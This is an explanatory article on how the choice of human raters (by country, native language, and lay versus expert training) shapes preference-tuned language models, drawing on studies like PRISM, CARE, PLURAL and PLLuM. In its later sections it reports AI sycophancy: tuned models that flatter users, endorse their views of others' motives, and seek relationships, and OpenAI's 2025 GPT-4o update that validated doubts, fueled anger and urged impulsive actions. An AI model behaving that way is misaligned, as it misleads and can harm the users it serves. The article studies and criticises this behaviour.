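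Meta asked the vendor for people who matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but the vendor could not provide such a group. People over 55 struggled with the rating software and often needed help by video call. They made up 12% of the American raters and 4% of the Indian ones. Of the Indian raters, 69% were men and about 82% had completed at least a post-secondary degree. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff had to read the explanations. The second wave targeted groups missing from the first, and the researchers then selected 2,215 people who roughly match their countries on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not also match education, and they warn against treating this subset as fully representative.

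The YouGov survey came closer to representing the general population, but it did not supply the dataset's comparisons. In India, it reached only people who read Hindi or English, which leaves out many speakers of other languages.

Statistical weighting can correct some of these imbalances. If people over 55 are 10% of the raters and 30% of the population, each of their ratings can count three times. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by researchers at the recruitment platform Prolific, used a more elaborate version of this method to adjust ratings from 23,404 British and American participants using census figures. But weighting assumes that the older people who took part resemble those who did not. Someone who rates chatbots online for money may want different things from someone of the same age who needs help over a video call to open the software.

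### Who gets to pick the model

PRISM, the source of the question about South Africa's president, was an earlier attempt to widen the pool of raters. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They matched samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, and set quotas for 33 other countries so that no region would dominate. The full sample still leaned toward White, Western and educated people.

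Participants talked with 21 models about anything they liked, about their values or about a controversial subject. In the opening turn they rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to the rater's profile.

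Background influenced what people asked. Americans raised abortion more often than participants from any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people. People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions but disagreed about the answers. One cluster of nearly identical prompts, on whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

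The choice of raters also affected model rankings. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings, and only about 900 participants came from outside the two census samples.

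In their third case study, the researchers simulated a group of raters choosing one model for everybody. They drew a group at random, chose the model that group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited the whole sample and subgroups within it. They repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 that contained only men, only White people or only people aged 45 and over.

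Small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, groups of men chose worse models for the population than mixed groups of the same size did. Groups of 100 White people chose models that gave the whole population slightly higher average satisfaction than the models representative groups chose, but non-White participants were worse off. This is possible because most of the sample is White, so the average mostly reflects White participants' satisfaction.

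*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a model can match a population's average opinion yet be badly wrong about the groups within it. Two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the population's average of 50%. A developer that checks its model only against a country's average opinion could miss this error, even with a perfectly representative sample.

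Even a better sample of raters cannot produce one model that satisfies everyone. In the American part of PRISM, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared beside three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model.

### From ratings to tuned models

The 2024 study ranked existing models but did not tune any. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. It also made a personalized version that learned a separate set of numbers for each rater, so it could answer each person differently. The study brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, to judge the results. They talked with both models, the original Llama, and a Llama given a written description of the participant, without knowing which was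 which.

They preferred both tuned models to the other two. The personalized version was only slightly better than the one tuned on pooled ratings, even though its judges were the people it had learned from. PRISM's candidate answers may be part of the reason. They were so similar that a model learned little about traditional values even from an AI judge that rated consistently. The median participant had also supplied only 19 comparisons, and people do not always rate consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by 15 to 90 points on the 100-point scale. The researchers searched specifically for large differences, so the number doesn't indicate how common they are.

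Participants' preference for the model tuned on pooled ratings does not show that a diverse pool is better than a narrow one. The original Llama had no extra tuning on this kind of conversation, and the study had no model tuned on an equal number of ratings from, say, Americans alone. The tuned models were also wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short tests, even though the traits may do harm over time.

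Neither project tuned separate models on raters from different countries, so neither tested how raters' location affects a tuned model. Both used lay raters, and neither tested the effect of expertise. Community Alignment offers part of what an experiment on location would need, because many people in five countries chose among answers that actually differ. The experiment would still have to keep prompts and candidate answers equivalent across languages and account for differences in raters' pay and education.

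## Native speakers rating answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture

People in five countries had broadly similar preferences on everyday requests such as wedding toasts. Local raters should be more useful when the questions are about their own culture, because they know things that outsiders don't. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a modest number of judgments by native speakers could improve models' answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture.

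### From scores to preference pairs

The CARE dataset contains 3,490 questions on the three cultures and about 31,700 answers, roughly nine per question. A main team of nine native speakers, paid $18 an hour, scored answers on a ten-point scale.

Suppose a rater scores three answers to the question of why people in China avoid giving clocks as presents. The first gives the usual explanation, that the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a dying relative, and gets a 9. The second says a clock reminds the recipient of time running out, which sounds reasonable but misses the pun, and gets a 5. The third claims that clocks look cheap and gets a 2. These answers form three preference pairs, each with a higher-scored answer and a lower-scored one. Nine answers with different scores could form 36 pairs, so a few thousand questions can supply a good deal of training data.

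The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92. In the American and German study, members of the same group reached only 0.33 to 0.44 when they judged toxicity. Questions about customs and history often have a right answer, which partly explains the difference. Raters also had instructions to rely on a reference answer. Two people who check the same text against the same reference will usually give similar scores, even if neither knew the answer beforehand. The high agreement is therefore little help in judging how much the raters' own knowledge contributed to the scores.

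Most of the annotators were international students or had lived abroad, so they were local by upbringing rather than by residence. This probably matters little for the clock question, but it could matter more for slang or for what people currently consider polite. Nine annotators across three cultures is an average of three per culture, and Arab culture spans some twenty countries with different dialects and customs.

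### Gains and failures

The most clearly reported gain was on Chinese culture, where the average score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.78 to 4.89 after tuning on the native speakers' preferences. That is a large improvement for a few thousand questions, though the tuned model still scored below the middle of the scale. Mistral 7B's score on Japanese culture barely changed.

Guo and colleagues found that models that already did better on a culture gained more from the tuning. This fits the tuning formula, which can turn an answer the model gives occasionally into its usual one, but keeps an answer it almost never gives rare.

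A model can also learn a new fact from the preferred answer itself, but a fact about clocks doesn't help it answer a question about Japanese funeral envelopes. More general habits carry over from one question to the next, such as giving the specific local reason when the model knows one. A model that has read little about Japan has few such reasons to give.

For such a model, more text from the country may help more than better raters. *DaKultur* (2025), a study of Danish, reports that training on native Danish data raised the share of models' answers that native speakers accepted from 14% to 42%. The native speakers only measured this improvement. Guo and colleagues warn that preference tuning can widen the gaps between models from different regions, because their developers have unequal access to culturally relevant text.

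### Did native raters cause the gain?

Guo and colleagues found that CARE improved cultural awareness more than larger, general preference datasets did. The advantage was small for Llama on Arab culture, where tuning on UltraFeedback, a general dataset rated by GPT-4, did nearly as well. Most of the benefit in that case apparently did not require an Arab rater, or even a question about Arab culture.

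The datasets also differed in more than their raters:

| Training data | Questions | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | About the three cultures | Native speakers |
| UltraFeedback | General | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer3 | General | People rating in their native language |
| MAPO | CARE's questions | An automatic method, without the human ratings |
| Missing comparison | CARE's questions and answers | Outsiders |

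The raters for HelpSteer3, a dataset from NVIDIA, also judged answers in their own language. So where CARE does better than HelpSteer3, the raters' native language can't be the whole reason, and the cultural questions are a more likely one. MAPO uses CARE's questions without human ratings, so a gap between MAPO and CARE could show that human ratings are useful, but not that the raters must be native speakers.

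In the missing experiment, two groups who read Chinese equally well, one raised in China and one raised elsewhere, would rate CARE's answers. Both groups would get the same pay and instructions, and half of each group would see the reference answers. The researchers would then tune a separate copy of one model on each set of scores, and native speakers who had not rated any of the training data would judge the results.

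If outsiders did as well as natives only when they had the reference answers, a developer could pay a few knowledgeable people to write references and recruit the other raters anywhere. If natives did better even when outsiders had the references, their advantage would come from something the references leave out, such as whether an accurate answer sounds rude. Comparing two more models, each tuned on a random half of the native ratings, would show how much difference chance alone produces. Adding a third group, of natives still living in China, would separate the effect of upbringing from that of residence.

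As a cheaper first check, the researchers could have outsiders rescore a few hundred answers and count how often they rank a pair differently from the native speakers. If they reversed only 2% or 3% of pairs, models tuned on the two sets of scores would probably be almost the same, and there would be little reason to train them.

Any such test should also account for the finding in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* that reward models score cultural answers mostly by surface features rather than by an understanding of cultural nuance. If native raters prefer answers that contain local words, a reward model might learn to reward the words themselves. The tuned model would then gain little of the raters' knowledge, even though the dataset contains it.

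### Preferences built from national surveys

Hiring raters in every country is expensive, but social scientists have already surveyed people in most large countries about their values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns answers from the Integrated Values Survey into preference data. The survey has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, and the released data covers 25 of them.

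The researchers drew a sample of 100 respondents from each country that matched its population on sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of survey questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped those about facts or religious belief itself. For each respondent and question group, they gave a language model the person's answers and demographic details and had it generate five situations in which someone like that might ask for advice. For each situation, the model also generated one short answer in line with the person's values and one against them, and a second step expanded both into full replies. This gives 100 × 41 × 5 = 20,500 preference pairs per country, or about half a million across all countries.

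In one of them, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises reporting the danger through official channels and staying out of the strike. The rejected reply argues that management can't fire everyone. The survey respondent saw neither reply, so the preference was inferred from what that person told an interviewer about protest.

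Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to tune a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They asked each version 900 questions covering nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's scores in GLOBE, an older survey of middle managers. Tuning reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the untuned model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

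A further experiment on India comes closer to isolating the source of the preferences. The researchers ran the same procedure on the invented characters in PersonaHub whose descriptions mentioned India. With about 5,000 pairs from each source, the invented characters reduced the error by 7.0% and the real survey respondents by 18.1%. The language model's idea of what Indians think was evidently a poor substitute for their actual survey answers.

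Next, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan chose which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country, without knowing which model had written each one. The table gives the estimated probability that they chose the survey-based model over the original Llama, and over a Llama tuned on choices by people from the same country in Meta's Community Alignment dataset. That dataset has no Japanese raters.

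| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama tuned on local raters' choices | 62% | 52% | – | 57% |

In India, the survey-based model clearly beat the one tuned on local raters' choices. In Brazil the two were about even, and the overall 57% is not statistically significant. The local raters' data had more training pairs (53,988 for India, against 18,096 from the survey), although one choice among four answers can yield three pairs.

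This result doesn't show that surveys are better than local raters in general. Community Alignment's raters chose the answers they personally liked, for any reason, including tone and length. Training on the survey data made the model take sides on questions of value, which is what the test measured. Agarwal and colleagues also asked evaluators which answer matched their own values, but analysed only the question about the country. A person's own values can differ from their country's. One Japanese evaluator wrote that society there emphasizes harmony, but personally cared more about individual expression. A user like that might prefer the answer less typical of Japan.

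The evaluators were also a narrow group. Of the 68 in India, 53 were men and 63 were under 40. Asking them about the whole country reduces the effect of their own tastes, but young men may have their own idea of what other Indians value.

### How different were the national models?

The five tuned models were much more alike than the five countries. On the seven-point scale, pairs of countries differed by an average of 0.494 points per dimension and pairs of tuned models by 0.089, so the models kept about 18% of the variation between countries. Training on only the preferred replies kept up to 30%. Some of the loss therefore comes from the tuning method rather than the survey data.

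These figures also suggest that much of each country's improvement had little to do with that country. India's average error fell by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943. Answers from models tuned for different countries differ by only about 0.089 points on average, so another country's model should have an error for India of at most about 1.03. Training on Brazilian or Japanese respondents, for example, would therefore have produced roughly three quarters of India's gain. India's model may differ from the others by more than the average, which would lower that share. Still, the models seem to have learned much the same thing from different countries' data, perhaps to take a definite position on a personal dilemma.

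If Indian users' satisfaction rose after a company tuned its model on Indian raters' preferences, the company would need to test a version tuned on raters from another country before it could attribute the increase to the raters' nationality. Agarwal and colleagues measured the distance between their national models but did not ask Indians to compare the Indian model with the Japanese one.

Survey data can also pass on attitudes that a developer would not want in a model. If a respondent said that men should have more right to a job than women, the procedure produced replies defending that view. The tuned models still changed little on gender equality, possibly because of Llama's earlier safety training. Local raters pose the same problem, but a developer can at least discuss difficult cases with them.

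Local raters can also catch mistakes that a survey can't. When the researchers checked 50 pairs by hand, they found that 98% reflected the respondent's values, but noted occasional lapses, such as Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. It might be sensible to use surveys to decide which values to represent and in what proportions, and local raters to check whether the resulting answers make sense.

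### Poland's own raters

Several countries have funded their own language models, partly to get answers that fit local culture. Their developers often mention local reviewers without measuring what those reviewers changed. For example, Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 34B received input from more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators to ensure cultural authenticity and alignment with Islamic values, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. An earlier paper on the same family of models, *ALLaM*, found that tuning on human preferences can make a model perform much better than larger, less aligned ones. That improvement may or may not have required Saudi raters.

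Poland's project is better documented. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish models that six research institutions built with money from the digital ministry. About 40% of the raters were researchers and trained specialists from the project, and the rest were contractors hired through the firm KODA.AI. Seventy people applied for the contractor positions and, as a test, scored model answers, corrected bad Polish and wrote better replies. Those who passed practised on 100 examples for which the project already had agreed answers, and only raters who matched the experts closely enough went on to the real work. In Coyne's terms, the Polish raters were partly supplying evidence about their language and culture and partly extending the project's judgment.

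In the main task, raters ranked four answers to a prompt, which gives up to six preference pairs. If all four were bad, they could write their own answer, which went to the top of the ranking and raised the maximum to ten pairs. A Polish rater could therefore add knowledge that none of the models had, which is impossible when raters only compare answers.

Kocoń and colleagues tuned models on English preference data, on their own Polish data, and on a mixture of the two. Once the Polish collection had matured, using it alone consistently gave the best results. Models tuned on English or mixed data were competitive on safety and on specific tasks, but they tended to make language errors and use unnatural phrasing, and they sometimes missed the Polish context. The researchers kept only about 5% of their machine-translated examples after checking them by hand, so translation did not easily solve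 these problems.

This is good evidence for collecting preference data in the users' language, but weaker evidence about who should rate the answers, because the English and Polish datasets had different prompts and candidate answers as well as different raters. A Pole living in Chicago, or a Ukrainian fluent in Polish, might have ranked the Polish answers in the same order.

Averaging the final scores hides large differences between them. The table compares Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Polish version built on the same base model. Each figure is the share of answers that an automatic judge rated at least as good as a reference answer.

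| Quality | Meta's version | Polish version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.606 | 0.717 |
| Correct Polish | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| Conciseness | 0.459 | 0.309 |
| Proactivity | 0.111 | 0.722 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 0.969 | 0.961 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average | 0.699 | 0.784 |

The Polish version's average is higher by 0.085. Proactivity alone accounts for 0.087, and the differences in the other six qualities roughly cancel out. Proactivity here means explaining the consequences of something harmful and suggesting countermeasures. Any developer could adopt that policy, and it has little to do with Poland. The gain in factual accuracy could reflect Polish knowledge, but this version was also trained on a large body of Polish text and on Polish example answers, so the gain can't be credited to the raters alone.

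The judge, a larger Llama model, was also unreliable on some qualities. Human reviewers agreed with 83% of its verdicts on correct Polish and 63% on conciseness, and it tended to be too generous on both. The small drop in correct Polish may therefore not be real. Many reference answers came from the project's own training collection, which may have favoured models trained on similar text.

The Polish project used both in-house raters and outsourced labelers from the same country, a rare chance to compare the two groups without differences in location. But staff at one institute, NASK, handled all the controversial and harmful prompts, while the contractors rated only neutral ones. This spared the contractors distressing material, but any difference between the two groups' ratings could come from the prompts. Having both groups rate a few hundred of the same neutral prompts would have been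 enough for a first comparison.

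## What trained raters and testers notice that users miss

Professional training might help raters judge answers in their subject, just as local knowledge may help native speakers judge answers about their culture. Some of the best evidence concerns emotional support, where an answer can please a distressed person without helping them much.

### Comfort and agreement

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums, two for venting and two for asking advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

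With help from a clinical psychologist, the researchers wrote a rubric of nine behaviours in three groups. Soothing means comforting or calming the person, or reassuring them of their worth. Reframing means offering another way to see what happened. Endorsing mostly means agreeing with the user about other people's motives or who is to blame. For example, a user might complain that a friend cancelled dinner out of disrespect. Going by the rubric's examples, "It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed" is soothing, and "Is it possible there might be other reasons they responded that way?" is reframing. "They clearly don't respect you" is endorsing, because it presents a guess about the friend's motive as a fact.

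Two language models scored nearly all of the roughly 9,000 answers. The table shows how many standard deviations each instruction moved the answers from the default.

| Instruction | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both instructions made the answers more comforting, but the friend instruction increased agreement with users while the therapist instruction reduced it. The share of answers that stated other people's motives or a future outcome as fact was 13 percentage points higher with the friend instruction than with the therapist instruction.

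Next, 94 American adults recruited through Prolific judged 90 of the answers. Each read one post and its three answers without knowing that a model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's answers 2.87 for helpfulness on average, the therapist's 2.78 and the default ones 2.73. They noticed some differences, since they correctly guessed which instruction had produced an answer 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

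The lay raters also filled in a simplified version of the rubric. For 60 of the answers, Chi and colleagues compared their ratings with those of two clinically trained raters from a university counselling program. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsing behaviour, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them, or 60%. Where both trained raters found no such behaviour, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. At these rates, if 30 of every 100 answers endorsed the user's view, lay raters would flag 18 of those 30 and about 10 of the other 70.

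With soothing, they erred in the opposite direction. They caught 86% of the instances but also saw soothing in 41% of the cases where both trained raters saw none.

### What lay ratings would teach a model

If raters like the friend's and the therapist's answers equally, they will choose each about half the time. A reward model trained on those choices gives both the same reward, so tuning doesn't change the model's existing habit of endorsing. The model never learns to distinguish comforting someone from agreeing with them. A developer that later instructed its chatbot to behave like a friend would get more endorsement, and could not predict this from its helpfulness ratings.

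The tuned model could also get worse. Chi and colleagues counted the two styles as equivalent if their average helpfulness differed by less than half a point, which is a loose standard for training data. They estimate that the friend's answers scored 0.10 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27. To see what this could mean for tuning, suppose that ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, that a rater prefers whichever answer scores higher, and that the starting model uses both styles equally often. With β = 0.1, the tuning formula then gives:

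| Friend's lead in helpfulness | Raters who prefer the friend | Tuned model answers like the friend |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 48% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 53% | 76% |
| 0.27 | 58% | 95% |

The study therefore can't tell us whether tuning on these ratings would reduce endorsement or make it the norm.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three AI graders to examine about 30,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In every dataset, all three rated the answers people preferred as more agreeable overall than the ones they rejected. The graders often disagreed about which individual answers were too agreeable, so the result is better evidence that people tend to prefer agreeable answers than of how strong that tendency is.

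### How reliable are the trained raters?

Chi and colleagues judged lay raters against a shaky standard. They measured agreement between the two trained raters with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsing, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

The 60% figure also covers only behaviour that both trained raters had spotted, which was presumably more obvious. We don't know how many of the same 30 instances a third counsellor would have caught. If it were 21, most of the lay raters' misses would reflect how hard the task is.

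Lay raters look better in another comparison, where their average endorsement scores agreed with the trained raters' average at 0.41, practically the same as the trained raters' agreement with each other. This comparison favors the lay group because averaging removes some of each person's errors. Individual lay raters barely agreed with one another about endorsement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08.

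Thirty instances are also very few. The 95% interval for the lay raters' success runs from 42% to 75%, and the uncertainty is probably greater because one answer could supply up to three of the instances. Lay raters caught 67% of reframing, which is well inside that interval, so it isn't clear that endorsement is harder to notice than reframing.

The experiment mainly tests expertise, but the trained raters also worked from a fuller rubric, drawn from the clinical theory they had studied. A lay rater who missed an endorsement had failed to apply a clinical definition, but that doesn't prove the answer would hurt anyone. Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to users afterward, and they point out that endorsement is sometimes right, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly.

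### Experts and crowdworkers judge empathy

An earlier study, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), used more conversations and more questions. It covered 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Each dataset had its own questions about the helper's replies, such as whether the helper dismissed the other person's emotions. Three communication experts answered all 21 questions, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of crowdworkers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

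The median weighted kappa between two experts was 0.58. Gemini agreed with the experts' median rating at 0.60 and the crowdworkers at 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its figures for the individual questions support 0.33.)

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Preference pairs stay the same if a rater scores every reply higher by the same amount, but they can change if the rater mistakes one kind of reply for another. In one conversation, the helper said, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

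Similarly, in 48% of the conversations in that dataset that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply was validating or understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way. The comparison is a little unfair, since a conversation could have up to 11 crowdworkers, which made a stray opinion more likely.

The experts also co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, so they may agree more than independently chosen experts would. Kumar and colleagues argue that training crowdworkers does not close the gap, but their figures leave this uncertain. In one dataset, EPITOME, the crowdworkers had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings.

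| EPITOME question | Two experts (median) | Experts and trained crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply show warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Does it explore the person's feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Does it show understanding? | 0.29 | 0.37 |

On two of the three questions, the trained crowdworkers agreed with the experts' median rating at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. In the other datasets, crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was below 0.35 on 14 of the 18 questions. An hour of practice may let a lay rater contribute much of what an expert does here, though the datasets differ in many ways and a median is easier to match than one person's rating.

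On six of the questions, crowdworkers' ratings agreed more closely than the experts' with those of the people who had asked for support (median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Crowdworkers may be better at guessing what makes an ordinary person feel heard. Or, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, crowdworkers and support seekers may both have given high scores out of politeness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

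When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, users' ratings conflicted with trained testers' impressions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), added that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

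During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If users' feedback has a weight of 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If β = 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model would give the candid answer 98% of the time at the 20% weight and 12% of the time at the 40% weight. OpenAI has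 not published its actual weights. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the main cause of the problem.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. These in-house raters were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. Their expertise was in chatbots, not mental health. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' unease. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

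Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes an investigation by *The New York Times*. It reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that the version won its A/B test because users came back more often. If this is right, OpenAI's testers had identified the problem quite precisely.

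The testers may have noticed more partly because they saw more of the model's answers. A user whose business plan the model calls brilliant can't tell from that answer whether it praises every plan. Anyone could check in minutes, without professional training, by submitting one good plan and one terrible one. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to a single answer, so even a large number of them can't show whether the praise was deserved.

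By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The previous version may also have had problems. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the *Times* investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

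OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. These changes gave in-house testers more influence over releases, but OpenAI still used users' reactions in training.

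OpenAI later brought in clinicians as well. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that experts who reviewed difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from an earlier model.

### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and lay readers can have opposite preferences in creative writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists several studies in which ordinary readers liked AI writing at least as much as human writing, and several in which literary experts preferred the human text. Those studies used different texts, but Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both groups judge the same ones in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.

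In one study, 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs and three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

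The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| Question and AI system | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
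| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models come from the study's odds ratios, which are 0.13 and 1.82 for writing quality. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human text. This equals the square of the ordinary odds, so both preferences look stronger than they were.

The difference between 27% and 57% would still have a large effect on tuning. With β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to produce either passage, a model tuned on the general readers' choices would produce the AI-style passage 95% of the time, while one tuned on the trained writers' choices would almost never produce it.

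Trained writers were especially likely to reject passages that detection software could recognize as AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers did not penalize such passages. The comparison mostly isolates expertise, since all the trained writers lived in the United States and the general readers came from the United States and Britain. However, the trained writers were paid much more for their judgments and had written the human passages themselves. They may have recognized their own profession's habits or disliked the work of a competitor.

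Fine-tuning the models on books, without using either group's ratings, narrowed the gap between the groups' judgments of quality from about 31 percentage points to 12. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper that counts each group's majority vote on a passage, reports a drop from 38.7 points to 6.7. A developer that wants to please trained writers may therefore benefit from giving its model better examples before paying for expert ratings.

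### A reward model trained on writers' edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on expert judgments. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had corrected, and treated each corrected version as better than its original. Like the Polish raters who could write their own answers, these writers were not limited to what a model had produced.

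The researchers compared the result with that of Skywork, a reward model built to rate how well answers follow instructions. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the same passage as the human judges. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Pairs judged | Trained on writers' edits | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| AI paragraphs and experts' corrections | 72.6% | 54.2% |
| Two passages by human writers, judged by experts | 67.3% | 34.0% |
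| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 55.8% |

The model trained on edits had an advantage in the first row, because the test paragraphs came from the same collection as its training data. Its result in the second row is more convincing, because its training data included no comparisons between two human writers. The public judged different texts, and every system did poorly on them, with none getting more than 60% right, so the third row doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned a taste the public doesn't share.

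The researchers then tested whether the reward model could improve new writing. Language models fine-tuned on the writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a random revision and the reward model's choice from 1 (best) to 3. The average rank was 2.26 for the drafts, 2.09 for the random revisions and 1.58 for the reward model's choices. Most of the gain came from the reward model's selection, so the writers' taste carried over to texts they had never seen.

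But the researchers used the reward model only to choose among finished revisions, not to tune a language model with reinforcement learning. No general readers ranked the revisions, so we don't know whether they would have liked the changes that pleased professionals.

### Where lay preference is the right target

If a story is meant to entertain general readers, the developer needs to know whether they enjoy it, and a professional's dislike of clichés is not a good reason to overrule them. General readers' preference for AI prose also appears outside paid surveys. In a blind quiz by *The New York Times* that Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite, more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. But in the experiment with trained writers, general readers' agreement on quality was only 0.08 after correction for chance, so a model tuned on their majority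 preference would disappoint many of them.

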